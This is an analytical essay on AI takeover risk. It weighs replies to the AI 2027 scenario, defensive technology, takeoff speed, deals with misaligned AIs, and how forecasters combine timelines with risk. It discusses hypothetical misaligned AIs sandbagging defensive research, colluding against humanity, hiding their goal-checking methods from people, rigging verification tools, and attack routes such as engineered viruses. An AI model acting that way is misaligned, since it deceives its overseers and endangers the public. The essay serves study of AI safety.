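Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with several of these conclusions, including that an "open source bad" mentality and a single dominant AI are dangerous. But he saw no contradiction in a world that cures cancer and still loses to the AI. In the version he imagines, the leading companies buy, join or crush their competitors during 2028, so nearly all the new inventions come from AIs working towards misaligned goals. The racing ending of the published story doesn't describe this consolidation.

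The researcher Abram Demski made the same point about Buterin's defences. If the best AIs all belong to one coalition and some device would block their takeover, they can avoid inventing it or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that people might notice. A company could ask an early model and a group of human experts to each list the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the model left out a good idea, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train against the behaviour.

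Kokotajlo compared this to the public's position with OpenAI. Many people want the company to promote rules that prevent it from gaining too much power, but when it does less than they want, they can't agree on whether that proves bad intent. Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison understated the pressure that a determined company could apply. If all of OpenBrain's staff wanted defensive technology, he argued, it would be like pressure from a government and most of civil society together. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had imagined that the leaders trusted the AI and a few employees were suspicious of it. Davidson's test would also be harder to apply to Agent-5, because the best ideas it left out might be ones that no human expert would have had.

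The personal checker has the same problem. In the racing ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so politicians can't have a trustworthy analyst on their phones. American officials would not trust a Chinese one, and it would be misaligned anyway. Demski added that even hundreds of AI companies might all make the same mistake, because they use similar methods and data. Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to unite against people and divide what they gain, as Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI do.

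These replies depend on alignment, and more time weakens them only if somebody uses it to learn how to build or recognise a loyal AI. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, thought recognising one might matter more. By 2028 the AIs might have a way to check each other's goals, which they would have to hide from people. If people discovered it, they would know which AIs to trust with the defences.

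One aligned company near the frontier would restore much of Buterin's argument. Davidson saw this as a reason to oppose merging everyone into a single AI project, since only one of several companies would need to solve alignment. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a less concentrated race, with four leading competitors. The alignment objection also doesn't apply to some defences. People can already buy air filters and ultraviolet lamps, and a misaligned AI can't sabotage a filter installed before the AI existed.

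### How much a few months matter

Kokotajlo granted that people could block any particular attack, including a biological one, if a rival company with an aligned superintelligence prepared countermeasures. But he feared a rival six months behind would lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the fastest period of progress, and at least one of them had an aligned AI. He expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months.

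Such small gaps could matter under the scenario's own numbers. When algorithms improve 50 times as fast as before and computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress is about 25 times as fast, because each supplies about half of ordinary progress. Two months at that pace produce more than four years of ordinary progress. In the earlier model, that is about 13 doublings, which exceeds the margin of 12, so a two-month lag would open a danger window even if defenders eventually received every gain. If overall progress were only twice as fast, two months would produce one doubling.

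Buterin accepts the general point. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but a small lead widens if growth accelerates. The worst case is a sudden leap that the first discoverer can immediately use to find all the other leaps.

This reply therefore depends on takeoff speed, and starting later doesn't refute it. If the same burst of progress began in 2040, a two-month lead would still equal 13 doublings. People would have had 13 more years to install filters and secure software, which could increase the margin, but the rival AI would be just as far behind.

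### Filters, armies and the time to build them

Davidson questioned whether a six-month lead would be decisive even during a fast takeoff, because a rival six months behind might have time to respond if a takeover requires years of building factories. The scenario gives some support to this, since two and a half years pass between Agent-5's political victory and the biological attack. A two-year programme of filters and sensors that started in January 2028 could finish before the attack, but only if the people in charge wanted it and Agent-5 did not interfere.

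Several commenters doubted that people would build defences in time. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research, let alone invested heavily in defences before the next disaster. Another commenter guessed that less than 1% of the population would have prepared for a biological attack. This doubt also applies to a slower timetable, because ten extra years don't help much if people ignore a danger until it has hurt them, although smaller disasters during those years might change their minds.

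Even good filters would leave a military problem. Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's measures might prevent a sudden, clean victory, and he expects reality to be messier than the scenario. But even if France, for example, protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies to avoid losing the war. In *AI 2027*, those economies' new factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

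Finnveden thought that Buterin's condition about local control was meant to prevent this, since a country with many independent security forces has no single army for an AI to capture. But he doubted that police forces could stand up to a national military, and suggested using AIs from different companies inside the military. Kokotajlo thought the United States could do this but wouldn't, because it would slow the country down in the race with China and leaders would already believe that OpenBrain's AI was safe. A slower race would weaken the first reason but not the second, which a long period without incidents might even strengthen.

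### Routes nobody defended

Demski also objected to Buterin's method of taking biology, hacking and persuasion in turn and showing that each attack might fail. A superintelligence would probably have a better plan than any that people can describe. Another commenter suggested that the AI could design a virus together with filters that stop every virus except that one. It could also keep a list of the people with good protection and send drones to kill them while poisoning the water supply, or make preparing for disaster unfashionable beforehand.

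This objection is strongest when the attacker is far smarter than the defenders. If people had ten years with AIs only slightly better than themselves, they could study more of the possible attacks with AI help. But however many defences they built, they couldn't prove that no other route existed, so the best answer is again to prefer measures that work against many attacks, such as clean air, which helps against both natural and engineered viruses. Some attacks would still get through, which Buterin's goal of deterrence allows for.

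Kokotajlo drew a different conclusion from the same difficulty. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep", relying more on protecting potential victims and less on stopping attackers, but Kokotajlo notes that societies control murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. For superintelligence, he would concentrate on aligning whichever AIs are strongest at the time, and he thinks it may be tolerable if weaker ones aren't aligned. He wants to achieve this through international regulation of AI development, without one dominant company or country. The two strategies are compatible, and each would reduce the damage if the other failed.

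### Deals with some of the AIs

The replies about misaligned rivals assume that those rivals would side with each other. Davidson asked why they wouldn't side with people. One AI could reveal the others' plot, and people could openly offer it a reward. Another commenter gave an example in which one AI helps people defeat two others in exchange for 80% of all future resources, more than it would get from a three-way split.

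Suppose the three AIs together have a 90% chance of beating humanity. An equal split is then worth 30% of the total to each. If people offer one AI 80% to side with them, that is the better deal if the AI thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that its side will win and people will keep their promise. Davidson noted that people might be able to offer less, since an AI may value further gains little beyond a certain share. But such an AI would care mainly about which deal was more likely to succeed, so a small offer would work only if it trusted people at least as much as it trusted the other AIs.

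Davidson thought people had an advantage here because they can make promises through courts and laws that they mean to keep. AIs plotting a coup, by contrast, are planning to break the law together, and successful revolutionaries often turn on each other. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought any such deal would be fake, because people couldn't check whether a superintelligence would honour it, and the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. If the AI supplied tools for checking its promises, it would rig them.

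Finnveden favoured offering deals but didn't expect them to prevent takeover reliably. He thought that past some level of capability, people probably couldn't tell which AI was lying about which. He also thought it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer large shares of future resources, even if it would work. Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually get good at making deals with each other while people might not. But he thought a few people could make a useful offer, and that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of the company.

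A slow takeoff would make this argument much stronger. People could make and keep small deals with AIs not much smarter than themselves, building a record that later AIs could examine. Companies would also have more time to persuade governments to make the promises binding, which matters because a handful of employees can't easily give an AI lasting legal rights. This doesn't answer Ruthenis when an AI is far beyond human understanding, so the useful deals would probably have to come early.

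### How fast the world has followed the scenario

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. On the measures for which the scenario gave numerical predictions, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group later described the pace as "more like 75%", and in its August 2026 update estimated it at 70% to 90%.

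The first grade includes a score of only 17% for how much AI was speeding up AI research. One of the graders, defending the grade in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, explained that the main reason was a mistaken starting point rather than slow growth since. The group had overestimated the speedup in early 2025 because METR had not yet published a study showing that AI tools could slow programmers down. The same grader added that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, and further ahead than when the grade was given. The grade therefore mixes measures of what AI can do with measures of how much people pay for it, which relate to the takeover threshold in different ways.

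A slower pace was also no great surprise to the AI 2027 team. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, 2027 was their single most likely year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo has since regretted not taking a colleague's advice to call it "AI 2028".

If the whole scenario ran at a constant fraction of its planned speed from its publication in April 2025, the milestones would move as follows.

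| Pace | AI that replaces the best programmer | Superintelligence | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | March 2027 | December 2027 | 9 |
| 90% | May 2027 | March 2028 | 10 |
| 75% | October 2027 | October 2028 | 12 |
| 65% | March 2028 | May 2029 | 14 |

At 65%, defenders gain 17 months before superintelligence arrives, but only five of those come after AI can replace the best programmers. A hospital that needed 15 months to prepare and started only at that milestone would finish too late in every row. Most of the benefit of the slower pace would go to people who prepared earlier, using weaker AI and measures that need no AI.

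The constant fraction is a crude assumption, since the pace in 2025 is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve once it does the research. *AI 2027* itself allows for that phase to be up to about five times slower or faster. Nine months would become almost four years at the slow end, which would answer much of the objection about small leads, and under two months at the fast end.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published its latest timelines update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, which points in the opposite direction from the February grade. An organisation that started preparing that day and needed 15 months would finish in February 2028.

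## How a moving threshold changes estimates of risk across timelines

An organisation that needs 15 months to prepare will be ready in some futures and too late in others, because nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. To estimate the total risk of takeover, a forecaster has to add up the risk over all the possible dates. Let "arrival" mean the first AI with some fixed set of abilities, such as being able to do all of AI research without people. If w₁ is the chance that it arrives in the first period, and r₁ is the chance that a takeover eventually follows if it does, the total risk is

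w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ.

If the takeover threshold moves, each arrival date needs its own r, because an AI with the same abilities would face different defences in 2045 than in 2027. If the threshold is fixed, the defences are the same at both dates, so a single r can seem sufficient.

The table shows three invented cases. In the first, nothing about the world changes. In the second, defences improve over time. In the third, people come to depend on AI faster than they learn to defend themselves against it.

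| Arrival | Chance | Risk if nothing changes | Risk if defences improve | Risk if dependence grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Late | 30% | 40% | 15% | 50% |
| **Total risk** | | **40%** | **26.5%** | **45%** |
| **Total risk if the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%** | | **40%** | **33%** | **42.5%** |

If defences improve over time, early arrival has a 30% probability but accounts for 45% of the risk. Suppose that, after news from AI companies, the forecaster revises the chances of early, middle and late arrival to 60%, 30% and 10%. A forecaster who uses a 40% risk for every date would conclude that the danger is closer but no greater. With improving defences, the total risk rises from 26.5% to 33%, because early arrival, when people are least prepared, is now more likely. If dependence on AI grows instead, the same revision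 lowers the total risk slightly.

Some people skip the sum and use the risk at their median date as their estimate. This works fairly well with the original chances, since the median falls in the middle period and gives 25%. After the news, the median falls in the early period and gives 40%, seven points too high. A forecaster using this shortcut would also raise the estimate by 15 points when the chance of early arrival moved from 49% to 51%.

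### Why later arrival might be safer

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares futures in which AI can do all of AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. MacAskill and Taylor wanted to work out in which of these futures people trying to improve the future can do the most good, which they call leverage, so they had to compare the risk of takeover at each date.

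In the 2027 scenario, a leading American AI company is ahead, and the world looks much as it did when Taylor and MacAskill wrote in January 2026. Governments and most industries outside software use little AI, the US government has made no major investment in AI safety research, and there is no binding international agreement. Software improvements drive a very fast takeoff, leaving little time to use human-level AI for safety work. By 2035, AI at least as good as that of 2026 has had about a decade to spread, so people are used to it and better able to adopt newer systems. China may be in the lead by then. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, AI is a deep part of the economy, and safety researchers have had 20 more years to work.

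In the 2027 scenario, the takeover threshold is nearly fixed because the AI arrives before defences have time to change. In the 2035 scenario, a decade of experience with AI should shorten the lag before defenders use each new system.

Forethought expects a lower risk of takeover on longer timelines, partly because more people and money will go into preventing it. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and Taylor and MacAskill think that could continue. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold in the eight extra years between 2027 and 2035. Society will also know more, with eight to eighteen extra years of progress in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity.

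Finally, takeoff will probably be slower if it comes later. AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips and helping to produce more of them. Software is the fastest of these feedback loops and AI will probably automate it first, so an early takeoff is likely to be fast. If each improvement in AI is hard to make, AI will also arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. A slower takeoff would make a takeover easier to prevent. The most promising methods use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, help train them and strengthen important computer systems against them, and these methods work less well if the stronger models pull far ahead.

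Only part of this argument concerns the takeover threshold. Stronger computer systems raise it by making a misaligned AI less likely to succeed, while better alignment research makes AI less likely to be misaligned. Forethought does not estimate the chance of a takeover at each date, so its argument supports figures that fall over time, like the 40%, 25% and 15% in the table, but not a particular rate of decline. Taylor and MacAskill also expect the spread of AI to help only on balance, since it could improve government decisions and defences against disease but also spread misinformation and let more people build biological weapons. The deep integration they describe for 2045 could also lower the threshold if people can no longer do without the AI.

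### Two reasons for doubt

Taylor and MacAskill think the best argument against their view is that current AI methods might be unusually safe. Developers first train today's models on human text, which gives the models a deep understanding of human values and makes it easier to train them to act on those values. An AI that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games would not start with that understanding. If superintelligence comes soon, it will probably come from current methods, but by 2045 developers may have replaced them.

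If developers in half of the late futures use a new method that triples the risk from 15% to 45%, the average late risk becomes 30%, and the total in the table rises from 26.5% to 31%. Late arrival would still be safer than early arrival, but no safer than the middle period. Current methods may also be losing their advantage already, because developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which need not involve human values.

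They also worry that a longer wait means more years of elevated risk before superintelligence arrives. AI might make engineered pandemics easier before anyone has the means to stop them, and great powers may be especially likely to fight while each fears the other will get superintelligence first. These are risks of catastrophe without an AI takeover, so they leave r unchanged, but they do affect whether delay is safer overall.

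Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over roughly the next century, assuming no AI takeover and no extreme concentration of power. Taylor's figures were 97% for 2027, 96% for 2035 and 95% for 2045, and MacAskill's were 98.5%, 97% and 95.5%. Combining Taylor's figures with the falling takeover risks in the table gives a total chance of catastrophe of about 42% for early arrival, 28% for middle and 19% for late. The extra years of danger add only two or three percentage points of risk, while takeover risk falls by 25 points. But Taylor calls her figures "illegible guesses", and the fall in takeover risk is invented.

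Forethought labels the piece a rough research note and says "We're less confident in its methods and conclusions." Taylor and MacAskill still think it quite likely that the risk of takeover is lower on longer timelines. They are much less sure how good the future would be without a takeover. Taylor estimated that it would be 29% better if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, and MacAskill estimated 54%. It would be worse again if full automation came by 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. They admit that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have put 2027 first.

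Their advice depends on what someone can contribute. People who already know the field and can start work now should probably focus on short timelines, and funders on timelines closer to 2035. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* similarly suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is.

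### Late arrival and deliberate delay

Lower risk in futures where AI arrives late does not show that delaying AI would reduce risk by the same amount. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the same difficulty with a forecast of how the economy will do if the Democrats win an election. People who ask for such a forecast usually want to know what a Democratic win would cause, which is a different question.

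Forethought argues that the difficulty of improving AI is one cause of both late arrival and slow takeoff. A treaty that delayed AI would not make it harder to improve. Suppose that, of the 25 points between early and late risk in the table, 15 come from slower takeoff and 10 from better preparation. A treaty that moved arrival from the early to the late period would then reduce the risk from 40% to 30%, rather than to 15%, unless it also slowed progress after AI arrived.

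Each r in the sum is a conditional forecast, which is unusually hard to make. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts expected gradual improvement.

### What current forecasts put a date on

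Published forecasts date different things. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several, including the time until an AI has a particular ability, until it has some effect on the physical world, until people can no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. Only some of these belong in w, while others already include r.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's 10 November forecast of AI abilities, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also put the chance of AI surpassing the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

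The main reason for the change was METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup this large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's model. The new date for the superhuman researcher depends on the method. It is mid-2028 when extrapolated from how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds up their work, and February 2027 in the group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate. Mowshowitz thinks the superhuman researcher is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

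The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that they had been unclear about this, and that some of them had been making the assumption while others hadn't thought much about it. Somebody who thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, and that it would rule out arrival before 2028, should reduce the 35–65% chance of arrival before then to 21–39%.

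These differences affect the total risk. Suppose "early" in the table means before 2028, and the remaining probability stays divided between middle and late in the same proportions. If defences improve, the total risk is about 27% with a 35% chance of early arrival and about 33% with a 65% chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed an expert panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms an expert in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely, so a sum of risk across timelines needs a separate term for the remaining 20%.

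Most of the gap between these experts and the AI Futures Project looks like real disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Definitions don't explain it. AI that beats the top experts at virtually everything is, if anything, a more demanding standard than the institute's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues give it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the panel answered months before METR's report, and part from the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody slows progress down.

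By contrast, Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report grades its own predictions each year, and rated two of its previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. Without a definition, nobody can properly grade this prediction or attach a risk to it.

A survey by AI Impacts, a research group, shows how much the wording of a question can change forecast dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the answers that 1,580 AI researchers gave in December 2024, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The researchers also gave a median chance of 10%,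 and an average of 18.3%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That estimate has no date and covers more than takeover. About 10% of the people invited responded, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from leading AI companies.

Some recent warnings are about events, such as Christiano's statement, made for himself and not as a member of OpenAI's board, that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls the idea that this could happen by May an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such extreme risks in a few years. It also notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version of METR's report, so outsiders can't check much of the case for such short timelines.

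An event forecast already includes the chance that the AI arrives and the chance that disaster follows, so multiplying it by the chance of arrival would count that chance twice. Lifland's statement that humanity "might no longer be in control" within three to twelve months is harder to interpret. An OpenAI employee complained afterward that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

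Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reports an interview in which Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, and the chance that the current course ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 70%. These figures are consistent with a 70% risk whenever superintelligence arrives, but also with a 90% risk if it arrives by 2029 and a 50% risk if it arrives later. He supports a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through global regulation, so he presumably thinks this would reduce the risk, but the 70% doesn't show by how much. Other single figures, such as Shlegeris's 35% and Barnett's 10% over 50 years, also don't show how much a delay would change the risk.

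### When the date is wrong

Forecasters will predict a takeover too early if they estimate when AI will gain a given ability and assume that the world will be no better defended by then. In the earlier model, a takeover became feasible in year 4 if defenders gained nothing from AI progress and in year 7 if they gained half of it. Forecasters can avoid this error by stating which defences the AI would face and how much of each year's progress will have reached them.

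Forecasts may also date the ability too early, as Naam thinks those that rely on benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he suggests that forecasters used benchmarks because they had no data on real work, and that they now have enough to update their forecasts.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found the opposite error. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and according to Todd, a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

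Naam and Todd could both be largely right, because Todd mostly compares forecasts with what AI has achieved since, while Naam asks how well those achievements carry over to messy work. A forecaster who gives a date for takeover should name the evidence behind it and say how a takeover attempt would differ from the tasks in that evidence.

The date in a takeover forecast can also be too late for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI progress. The threshold may fall as people come to depend on AI, a misaligned AI may act before it reaches the threshold, and the last chance to prevent a takeover may come years before the takeover. A forecaster should therefore state whether the date is for a feasible takeover, a first attempt or the last chance to prevent a takeover, and whether the estimate allows for a falling threshold.

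Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A forecaster who predicts that AI will gain an ability two years later than it does, and also ignores defences that would delay a takeover by two years, gets the right takeover date. The forecast will look reliable until one of the errors changes. If AI progress speeds up, for example, defenders will have less time to use each new system, and the two-year delay might shrink to a few months.

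Stating the assumptions also makes revisions easier to interpret. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times between April and November 2026. Readers who know only the new date can't tell whether the group has changed its view of AI or of the world the AI will enter.

### When the risk is wrong

A forecaster can get the date right and still make r far too high by treating a danger window as permanent. Suppose that by "a reasonable chance" Christiano meant 5% over the next six months. The total risk would be about 64% if the danger continued at that rate for ten years, but about 10% if defenders caught up after one year. The six-month estimate is the same in both cases, so the forecaster also needs to state how long the danger would last and what would end it, such as the spread of better defences or a reliable way to align AI.

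An undated estimate of total risk can mean different things. A researcher in the AI Impacts survey who answered 10% could have meant a small risk that continues for decades, or a larger one that applies only if AI arrives before society is ready. The difference matters for policy because a year's delay would help much more in the second case. A survey could distinguish the two beliefs by asking for separate risk estimates for AI arriving by 2030, by 2040 and later.

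Forecasters can also underestimate the risk by counting improving defences twice, first to move the date of a takeover later and then to reduce the risk at that date. If the date is when an AI crosses the takeover threshold, the AI by definition has a serious chance of taking over, however good the defences have become.

Suppose that better defence accounts for ten points of the table's fall from 40% to 25% in the middle period and 15 points of its fall from 40% to 15% in the late period, and that better alignment research accounts for the other five and ten points. If the chances of 30%, 40% and 30% refer to when an AI first has a certain ability, the forecaster should count all of these reductions, and the total risk is 26.5%. If they refer to when an AI crosses the threshold, the dates already reflect the better defences, so the forecaster should count only the reductions from alignment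 research. The risk is then 35% in the middle period and 30% in the late one, and the total is 35%.

A forecaster can therefore state which of the two the dates refer to, and list the contributions of defence and alignment research separately. They can also recalculate the forecast as if defences stopped improving today. If both the dates and the risk at each date change, the forecast has counted defences twice.
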